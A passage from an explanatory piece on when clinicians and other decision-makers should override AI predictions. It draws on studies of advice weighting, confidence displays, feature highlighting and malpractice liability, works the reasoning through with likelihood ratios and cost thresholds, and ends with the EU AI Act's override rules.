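A radiologist who combined her own evidence with the AI's perfectly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and would count as the AI's evidence only what it added to her own reading. The radiologists instead gave the AI's evidence too little weight, with *b* below *d*. They also double-counted, as described earlier, by treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own even though both came from the same X-ray.

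Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a shadow, decides it is harmless, and puts the chance at 5%. The AI estimates 30% based on the same shadow. If she treats that as independent evidence, she will raise her estimate to 17%. But if the AI's estimate reflects nothing she hadn't already considered, she has counted the shadow twice and should have stayed at 5%. Giving the AI's evidence half its proper weight would take her only to 9%, so in this case underweighting partly offsets the double counting. Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting alone would never make the AI's advice harmful, so the harm came from double counting. A radiologist who only underweighted the advice would sometimes fail to change her mind when she should, but any change she did make would be justified.

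For that reason, they calculate that most cases would be best left to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and that few should go to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate. If radiologists learned to combine that estimate properly with their own judgment, many more cases should go to them with the estimate.

### Which overrides helped?

How often people override seems to matter less than what they base their overrides on. Dawes and colleagues suspected that people would do better if they overrode less often, but later evidence only partly supports this. The forecasters who tweaked nearly every forecast wasted much of their effort. However, the good and bad judges overrode equally often, and the merchants in the profitable experiment changed the forecasts for about four in five established products.

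In the cases where overrides did best, people usually had information from outside the software's data, such as the merchants' conversations with suppliers, or the software had little data. Overrides did worst on mature products with long sales records. A clinician who is 60% confident based only on the same record the AI read is in a similar position, and the history of clinical prediction suggests that she should usually defer to the AI.

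Overrides also improved decisions more when a mistake was expensive for the person or the company, as with high-margin products and large changes to a forecast. These are correlations within each study, and none of the studies randomly varied how much people cared about each case. A company can still act on them without knowing the reason, by asking for human review in the kinds of cases where it has improved decisions before.

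Choosing who should be allowed to override is harder. The bail study suggests letting the best 10% of judges override the algorithm and having the rest follow it, but Angelova and colleagues could estimate the size of that group much better than they could identify its members, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge. A clinician who disagrees with an AI a few dozen times a year would take far longer to show that she belonged in such a group. A retailer can learn from thousands of new products, so it can find out much sooner that its merchants should judge them.

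## Why do people miss the cases they should override, and what helps?

People can also go wrong by failing to override, giving up a right answer after seeing that a confident AI disagrees. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), Cao, Liu and Huang showed 50 people without medical training 15 photographs of skin lesions, three of which were melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person answered "cancer" or "benign" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own.

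One of the melanomas, case C2, closely resembles the running case. The AI called it benign with 94% confidence. Working alone, 86% of the participants correctly answered "cancer", with an average confidence of 63%. After they saw the AI's answer, only 46% were right. For C13, a harmless lesion that the AI called cancer with 82% confidence, the share of right answers fell from 74% to 32%.

The AI's answer alone was enough to change many minds, and most participants never saw the "94%". One group saw only the answer, and a second also saw the AI's raw confidence, which was poorly calibrated. The other two groups saw a calibrated version, either as a percentage or as a count of similar images. The AI was wrong about three of the 15 lesions. When participants had been right about one of these, they switched to the AI's wrong answer 44% of the time in the group with no confidence figure, and 50%,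 61% and 57% of the time in the other three. There were only 86 such cases in total, so those differences could easily be due to chance.

The study's counts also imply that people were no more likely to resist the AI when it was wrong than when it was right. They disagreed with it 375 times. They switched in 154 of the 289 cases where the AI was right (53%) and in 46 of the 86 where it was wrong (also 53%).

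Refusing to switch would have been worse, though, because the participants were right in only 23% of the disagreements. They got 53% of all cases right alone and 67% with the AI, but could have reached 80% by copying it every time. They called more than half of the harmless lesions cancer, although they had learned in training that only one lesion in five was. On C15, a harmless lesion, 94% of them answered "cancer", with an average confidence of 71%. They were more confident about C15, where nearly all of them were wrong, than about C2, where most were right, so they couldn't have used their confidence to decide which of the two answers to stand firm on.

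### The same weight for every case

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, offer an explanation for errors like these in tasks where people predict a number. They call it naive advice weighting. People average their own prediction with the algorithm's,

final prediction = *w* × own prediction + (1 − *w*) × algorithm's prediction,

and use much the same weight *w* every time, whether or not they know something valuable that the algorithm doesn't.

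Suppose a shop's algorithm forecasts sales of bottled water from past sales. The manager reads the sales history badly and always expects 30 bottles too few. But unlike the algorithm, she knows when there is a festival in town, which adds 20 bottles to sales.

| | Algorithm | Manager alone | Average of the two | Actual sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary week | 100 | 70 | 85 | 100 |
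| Festival week | 100 | 90 | 95 | 120 |

In the ordinary week she has nothing to add, and averaging makes the algorithm's perfect forecast worse. In the festival week she should forecast more than the algorithm, but averaging gives her less because her own number is lower. No other weight would fix this, because an average always lies between the two forecasts and the right answer is higher than both. If she used the algorithm's 100 and added 20 only in the festival week, she would be right in both weeks.

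The same can happen with probabilities. In the clinic where 5% of patients are ill, the AI's 10% and the clinician's 60% combined to 76% when their evidence was independent. A clinician who averages the two gets 35% and answers "healthy".

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to give the algorithm's prediction the same weight for every product, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. They followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't.

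The skin-lesion results look similar, since people switched at the same rate whether or not they should have. But that study didn't test for a constant weight, and its participants had no private information because they and the AI looked at the same photograph.

### Telling people what the algorithm uses

If people give the algorithm the same weight every time because they don't know what information it uses, telling them should help. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. Prediction error fell by 25%. A shop manager with such a list could see that it doesn't include the festival.

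To stop people from averaging at all, a third experiment steered them towards departing from the algorithm only because of their private information, and error fell by 34%.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* gives a theoretical reason why this should work. It compares asking a company's staff for their own forecast with asking them how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that they have and it doesn't use. The paper proves that the second question leads to more accurate predictions when people's judgments contain random error. The manager's error is constant, not random, but her forecast still shows how the two questions differ. Her answer of "90" in the festival week combines something she knows (add 20) with something she does badly (reading the sales history). To answer the second question, she would only need to give the 20.

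She can answer it properly only if she knows which inputs the algorithm uses. If they already include a calendar of local events, her extra 20 bottles will go unsold.

Holstein and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. They asked 664 people to estimate the prices of houses in an American town with the help of a model. Participants saw eight facts about each house, but the researchers hid three of these from the model: the quality of the materials, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. One group received no warning about this. A second learned about the missing facts once, before practising on 12 houses. A third also saw a reminder beside every house.

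In all three groups, people's estimates were closer to the true price than the model's, by an average of about $17,500 without a warning, $15,600 with a single warning and $20,200 with constant reminders. Neither the single warning nor the reminders made a statistically significant difference to accuracy overall. The single warning increased the error among people with less experience of looking at houses for sale.

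The reminders did change how experienced people worked. Without them, some ignored the model, and one wrote that its predictions didn't help at all, "especially since they were missing information". With reminders, experienced participants' estimates depended much more on the model's price and the three missing facts together. One described starting from the model's price, assuming the model had treated the missing facts as average, and then adjusting up or down. The same approach worked in the third demand experiment.

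Accuracy barely changed, probably in part because people didn't need the prompts. They had only eight facts to look at, and during practice they saw the true price after every house. Across the three groups, 80% mentioned using at least one of the facts the model lacked. A clinician has far more facts to consider and may wait weeks to learn whether she was right, so reminders could matter more to her. This is a guess, since nobody in the experiment was in that position.

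The house prices also show why a list of missing inputs isn't enough. Adding the quality of materials to the model raised its accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, and adding bathrooms raised it by another 4.6. Adding the type of heating raised it by only 0.8, even though heating is one of the best predictors of price on its own, because facts the model already had, such as a house's age, can provide much of the same information. During practice, inexperienced participants told that the model lacked the heating type tried to use that information themselves, but stopped once they had seen enough true prices.

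### How often was the AI right about similar cases?

An AI's overall accuracy doesn't help anyone decide which of its answers to reject. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tried giving people a more specific figure. They asked 272 Americans to judge from census data whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000. The AI was right about 32 of the 40. One group worked without the AI, and the others saw its answers with different kinds of extra information.

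| What participants saw | Right answers |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer, after learning that it is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| AI's answer and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| AI's answer, its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI, getting between one and two more answers right out of 40. The researchers produced the figure for similar people by training a second model on the AI's mistakes. This model sorted people into groups by characteristics such as age and education, and the display showed how often the AI had been right within the group.

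In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), four of the researchers and a colleague from a medical center later recommended this kind of display to hospitals. Its abstract describes the same experiment and reports that showing accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support that claim, although this is the help a clinician would need in the running case.

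The AI was wrong about eight of the 40 people, with suitably low confidence on four and misleadingly high confidence on the other four. Participants who saw either its confidence or its accuracy for similar people were less likely to follow the low-confidence mistakes than participants who saw only its answer, but more likely to follow the high-confidence ones. Those who saw the accuracy figure followed the high-confidence mistakes slightly less often than those who saw the confidence figure, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

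The experiment's design made any other result unlikely. Behzad and colleagues chose the 40 people so that the AI's confidence always agreed with its accuracy for similar people. When its confidence was above 80%, so was its accuracy. The accuracy figure therefore couldn't help people spot the AI's confident mistakes, and the study can't show what would happen if the figure were low in those cases.

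A display of similar past cases could in principle help people see when to override the AI. In an earlier example, the AI gave 100 patients a 10% chance of illness, but 8 of the 20 with a certain medical history were ill. For a patient with that history, the AI would be 90% confident of "healthy", while the display would show that it had been right only 60% of the time. But someone has to find such groups first, and the second model in the income experiment was right only 66% of the time about whether the AI had made a mistake, on a test where guessing would score 50%. The display also can't include signs that a clinician sees at the bedside but that aren't in the record.

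### Showing facts instead of an answer

Another option is for the software to give no answer. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, model an algorithm that reads a whole record and picks out a few facts for a person who has to make the decision but doesn't have time to read everything. Guo and Spiess argue that facts are easier to combine with what a person already knows than a bare prediction is, and that people can check whether the facts are true.

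A lot depends on how the person interprets the selection. Suppose the software always highlights a patient's most alarming result, and today it highlights a slight fever. A sophisticated reader, in the model's terms, realises that every other result must be less alarming. A naive reader assumes that the rest of the record is about average for someone with a slight fever, which makes the patient seem sicker than he is.

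Guo and Spiess prove that the best way to choose facts for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones. Finding it can also take an impractical amount of computation. They therefore recommend simpler methods designed for naive readers, which sophisticated readers can use too.

One simulation tested this with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis. Choosing up to ten facts to suit each home reduced the simulated reader's loss by more than half compared with showing the same ten facts for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 available facts. More information can make a naive reader's estimate worse because some true facts push it in the wrong direction. For example, a cheap house may have several features that usually belong to expensive ones, and leaving those out brings the estimate closer to the truth.

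However, the algorithm can leave out misleading facts only if it can identify them. In the basic model it can, because it has access to everything that determines the loss. A hospital's AI doesn't have the true diagnosis, so if it is wrongly confident that a patient is healthy, it may leave out the results that would have changed the clinician's mind.

The simulation had no human participants. In the earlier house-price experiment with 421 people, highlighting improved estimates with one AI and worsened them with the other.

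### When the outcomes contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians stop trusting a faulty AI once they have seen enough patients. In two online experiments, 223 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. After deciding whether to give a patient the drug, the physician immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

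The AI's labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each labeled group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups in the first experiment and 0 for both in the second.

| | Patients given the drug | Average rating of effectiveness | Correct rating |
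| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug works, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Drug doesn't work, "high sensitivity" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug doesn't work, "low sensitivity" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Following the labels made them look true. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover on average, compared with about 14 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients, because more of the first group got the drug. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare the treated patients in the two groups, 70% of whom had recovered in each.

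That doesn't account for the second experiment, where about 21 of 30 patients would recover in each group, whatever the physician did. There, physicians had too few untreated patients to compare with. The average physician left only six or seven of the "high sensitivity" patients untreated, and saw about 16 recover after taking the drug. Someone who seldom sees what happens without the drug can easily credit it with those recoveries. Vinas and colleagues found that physicians who gave the drug more often also tended to rate it as more effective, though a correlation can't show which caused which.

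In the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes to AI had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug, and neither did how reliable they thought this AI was. So a physician who is sceptical about AI in general may still act on an AI's labels.

The experiments probably exaggerate how easily doctors are misled in practice. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients, and saw the AI's label before making any decision. Nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to it may have been a reasonable way to start. That defends the treatment decisions better than the ratings, which physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes. An earlier study by the same researchers found the same pattern among members of the public when the classification wasn't presented as an AI's, so the results don't show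 that AI is especially misleading.

Doctors seem to be better at resisting wrong AI advice when they know the subject. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics, describes an experiment in which an AI gave wrong diagnoses with convincing explanations. Experienced physicians were as accurate as before, while medical students were more likely to go along with the AI. But experience doesn't always protect them. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study, gave general practitioners invented AI advice about skin lesions. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, and the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points.

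### Starting from the AI's number

Together, these experiments support a four-step procedure. Researchers have tested some of the steps separately, mostly with members of the public predicting prices or sales, but none of these studies tested the whole sequence with clinicians.

1. **Judge first.** The clinician writes down her estimate, and her reasons for it, before she looks at the AI's. This won't be enough by itself, since the people who looked at skin lesions also answered first and still gave up many correct answers. But it keeps a record of what she thought, and the general practitioners show why she will need one. Their confidence after seeing the advice was higher even though their diagnoses were worse. Judging first also guards against the drop in effort that Agarwal and colleagues found when people saw a confident AI.
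2. **List what the model lacked.** She compares her reasons with the AI's inputs, which means that the hospital has to show her what those are. The house-price experiment suggests putting the list beside each case, because a single warning at the start made less experienced people worse.
3. **Ask whether the inputs already reflect it.** A fact can be missing from the inputs and still add almost nothing, as the type of heating did. This step guards against the double counting that Amin and colleagues analyse.
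4. **Adjust the AI's estimate for whatever is left.** She starts from the AI's number and moves it only for those facts, instead of averaging it with her own.

In the running case, the clinician writes down 60% and then sees the AI's 10%. Her conclusion should depend on what is left after the third step. The likelihood ratios below come from the earlier examples, and each applies to patients whose records look alike to the AI.

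| What is left on her list | Likelihood ratio | Updated chance of illness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 10% |
| Breathlessness, partly reflected in a low oxygen reading | 1.8 | 17% |
| A bedside sign that nobody has recorded | 13.5 | 60% |

This calculation doesn't use her original 60%. She should treat that number as a prompt to look for the reasons behind it. If she can't find a reason that the AI lacked, she should usually accept "healthy", however strongly she felt before.

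A clinician will rarely know a sign's exact likelihood ratio. But if the AI is 90% confident that a patient is not ill, she can ask whether, among patients with similar records, the sign is at least nine times as common in those who are ill as in those who are not. If she has to think hard about whether it is even twice as common, the sign is too weak to justify overriding the AI.

The procedure wouldn't have preserved the correct answers on C2. The participants had seen only the same photograph as the AI, so their lists would have been empty and all of them would have deferred. The steps help people use information the AI doesn't have, but they can't identify someone who reads the same image better than the AI. A dermatologist who believes she reads images better than the AI needs a record of past disagreements in which she turned out to be right.

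## When do costs and responsibility justify an override?

The procedure ends with a probability, but the clinician still has to decide what to do. If nothing on her list was new to the AI, she should accept that the patient has a 10% chance of being ill, but she can still reject the AI's recommendation to send him home. The label "healthy" only means that the AI puts the chance of illness below 50%, and 50% is the right threshold only if missing an illness is exactly as bad as treating a healthy person.

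### The action threshold

Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm (treating someone healthy) and *M* the cost of a miss (not treating someone ill). If the chance of illness is *p*, treating costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, and not treating costs *pM*. Treatment is the better choice when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for treatment is a 1/20, or 5%, chance of illness. The AI's own estimate of 10% then supports treatment, although its label is "healthy". Among 100 patients with that estimate, 10 are ill. Treating all of them causes 90 false alarms, while treating none causes 10 misses, which are as bad as 190 false alarms.

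*M* should include only the harm that treatment would have prevented, so it is small for a disease with no useful treatment, however serious the disease is. The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the relative costs that a threshold implies. The 20% threshold in the earlier example of heart-risk models makes sense if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm.

Unequal costs change how strong private information has to be. To justify treatment when the AI is "healthy" with confidence *c*, the clinician needs

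likelihood ratio > [*c* / (1 − *c*)] × *F*/*M*.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Action threshold | Likelihood ratio needed when the AI gives 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 9 |
| 2 | 33% | 4.5 |
| 6 | 14% | 1.5 |
| 9 | 10% | 1 |
| 19 | 5% | 0.47 |

Breathlessness, with its ratio of 1.8, raised the chance of illness to only 17%. That is far too low to make "ill" the more likely answer, but it justifies treatment if a miss is six times as bad as a false alarm. In the last row, treatment is right even if the clinician has noticed something that halves the odds of illness.

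The same difference in harm makes it harder to override the AI when it recommends treatment. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as unnecessary treatment, the clinician should be more than 95% sure that the patient is healthy before she sends him home.

### Changing the action while probably being wrong

Dawes, Faust and Meehl, who mostly argued against overriding, gave an example in which a formula's chance of being right falls from 80% to 60% when a clinician disagrees with it. The formula is still more likely to be right than she is. But suppose its answer is "healthy" and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, so treatment is the better choice when the chance of illness is above 33%. Her disagreement raises that chance from 20% to 40%, which makes treating the patient better than sending him home. The second radiologist's opinion in the X-ray study could be worth following for the same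 reason.

If she treats 100 such patients, 60 of them will turn out to be healthy. An auditor who counted correct answers would conclude that she should have deferred. The test by Campagner and colleagues has this problem. It checks whether the AI was wrong in more than half of the cases where the human prevailed, which gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. A hospital with unequal costs should count the two kinds of override separately. When a clinician treats against the AI's advice, the share of those patients who are ill needs to exceed only the action threshold. When she withholds treatment against its advice, the share who are healthy needs to exceed one minus the threshold.

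### When to gather more evidence

Often a clinician doesn't have to decide yet whether to override the AI, because she can order a test, ask a colleague or see the patient again tomorrow. This is worth doing only if some possible result would change what she does, and if the expected benefit outweighs the downsides of the test and the delay.

Suppose a further test detects 90% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, its errors are unrelated to the evidence so far, and a miss is again 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Among 100 patients with a 10% chance of illness, the test finds 9 of the 10 ill patients and flags 9 of the 90 healthy ones. Treating only those who test positive leaves one miss and 9 false alarms, which together are as bad as 28 false alarms. Treating everyone at once would cause 90 false alarms. Testing first is therefore better as long as the burden of testing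 each patient is less than 0.62 times that of a false alarm.

The same test can't change the decision for a patient with the bedside sign, whose chance of illness is 60%. Even after a negative result, his chance of illness would be 14%, well above the 5% threshold, so she should treat him either way. At that threshold, the test can change the decision only when the chance of illness before testing is between about 0.6% and 32%.

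Delay also harms the patients who turn out to be ill. In the group with a 10% chance of illness, waiting for a free test is better than treating immediately unless the delay does more than about a third of the harm of missing the illness. Delay could easily do that much harm with sepsis, but this is much less likely with a slow-growing tumour. If antibiotics can be stopped safely, the doctor may be able to avoid choosing between waiting and treating by starting them now and stopping if the lab culture is negative.

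### Costs can go into the software

A hospital can build this arithmetic into the AI instead of leaving it to the clinician. If the hospital thinks a miss is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, it can set the AI to recommend treatment whenever its estimate is above 5%. The AI would then recommend treating the patient in the running case, and the clinician wouldn't need to override it. If she didn't know about this setting and lowered the threshold again herself, she would be counting the harm of a miss twice.

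People can also easily use high stakes to excuse a poor override. A general belief that misses are worse than false alarms justifies a lower threshold for everyone. It doesn't explain why a clinician treated one patient at a 10% risk and sent another home at the same risk, when a miss or false alarm would have been equally harmful for both. Similarly, a preference for releasing more people couldn't explain why most judges in the bail study did worse than the algorithm. Clinicians can guard against this by writing down how much worse a miss is than a false alarm before they see the cases. Someone who treats at a 1% risk implies that a miss is 99 times as bad, and may not want to defend that figure.

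In the JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), Emanuel, Khosla and colleagues argue that AI working alone is likely to outperform both physicians and physicians assisted by AI at five tasks, including diagnosis, choosing tests and prescribing treatment that follows guidelines. They write that having humans correct the AI will probably make it perform worse. Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can introduce errors.

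If both kinds of error were equally harmful, that figure would mean that a clinician needed a fact with a likelihood ratio above 999 to overturn a typical answer. The history of overrides gives Emanuel's worry some support. But his argument is about tasks with a correct answer, and whether a particular patient should accept a risky treatment depends partly on what the patient wants. A false alarm may harm a frail man who lives alone much more than the average patient the hospital used to set its threshold. If the clinician knows this and the AI doesn't, an override can be justified even if she accepts the AI's probability exactly. Software could also ask patients about such things, and then this reason to override would no longer apply.

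### Who answers for the decision?

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, argue that some medical work should stay with doctors however accurate AI becomes (summarised in UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some kinds of diagnosis. But trials and guidelines are based on populations that many patients don't resemble, and they write that "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine". Someone must then answer for the deviation, and they think clinicians weigh the options differently from an AI because they will be held responsible and it won't.

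This is a good argument for having a clinician decide which risks to take with the patient. But taking full responsibility for her 60% estimate doesn't make her more likely to be right about whether the patient is ill. Having something to lose doesn't reliably improve decisions either, as the example of judges facing re-election showed.

A clinician's own stake can also differ from the patient's. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a specialist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the AI's output, the patient may have a biopsy he doesn't need. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable if the nodule turns out to be cancer.

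### Mock jurors and the cost of disagreeing

There are few legal precedents, so researchers have tested this risk on mock jurors. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the main study in NEJM AI in June 2025, and Bettelheim (2026) reports its results in the Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who was being sued after missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned them to versions with no AI, an AI that also missed the problem, or an AI that found it. Some participants also learned the AI's error rates.

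When the AI had found a brain bleed that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient. That share was just over 56% with no AI and 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In the cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the tumour. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced support for the patient from a half to a third.

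In all these cases the radiologist wrongly answered "healthy", whereas in the running case the AI gives that answer. If the clinician treats the patient and he turns out to be healthy, any complaint would be about unnecessary treatment, which the study didn't test. If she defers and he turns out to be ill, having agreed with the AI would be far from a complete defence. Her position would resemble that of the radiologist whose AI also missed the bleed, and half of the participants still sided against that radiologist.

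Legal risk can push doctors towards too much testing and treatment. Suppose a miss harms patients four times as much as a false alarm, so the right threshold for treatment is a 20% risk. If fear of a lawsuit leads a doctor to treat a miss as nine times as harmful as a false alarm, her threshold falls to 10%. Patients with a risk between 10% and 20% then get treatment that, on balance, isn't in their interest. Jurors won't see the overrides that spared patients a needless biopsy, because nobody sues over those.

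Reading the scan twice may reduce the risk. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later study by the same group, in which 282 mock jurors considered the same brain-bleed case. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, a smaller majority, 53%, thought so. This gives clinicians another reason to judge first, though the study can't show whether the independent first reading mattered or just the extra effort.

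What the AI recommends matters as well. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. The doctor had accepted or rejected an AI's advice to give either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision. The American averages were:

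| | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor rejected the AI's advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor gave the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Doctor gave the nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The average rating was about 0.4 points higher when the AI supported the dose, whichever dose the doctor gave. It was about 0.3 points higher for the standard dose, whether or not the AI supported it. A doctor who rejects nonstandard advice to give standard care therefore loses the first advantage but gains the second, and Tacconelli and colleagues found no meaningful difference between accepting and rejecting such advice. Rejecting an AI's recommendation of standard care was the riskiest choice, but its average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale. These results come from a single imaginary case about treatment, not diagnosis.

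The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to move some of the liability away from doctors. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems. In November 2026, the AMA also called for federal and state laws to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients.

### What European law requires

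Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation. Those people must also be able to understand the system's limitations and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The article doesn't set out when an override is justified, and it doesn't protect a clinician from liability if their override turns out to be wrong.

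These rules don't apply yet. Under an amending law, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that the later date applies to most diagnostic AI, because it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hospital could therefore keep using an older diagnostic AI that was never designed to meet Article 14.
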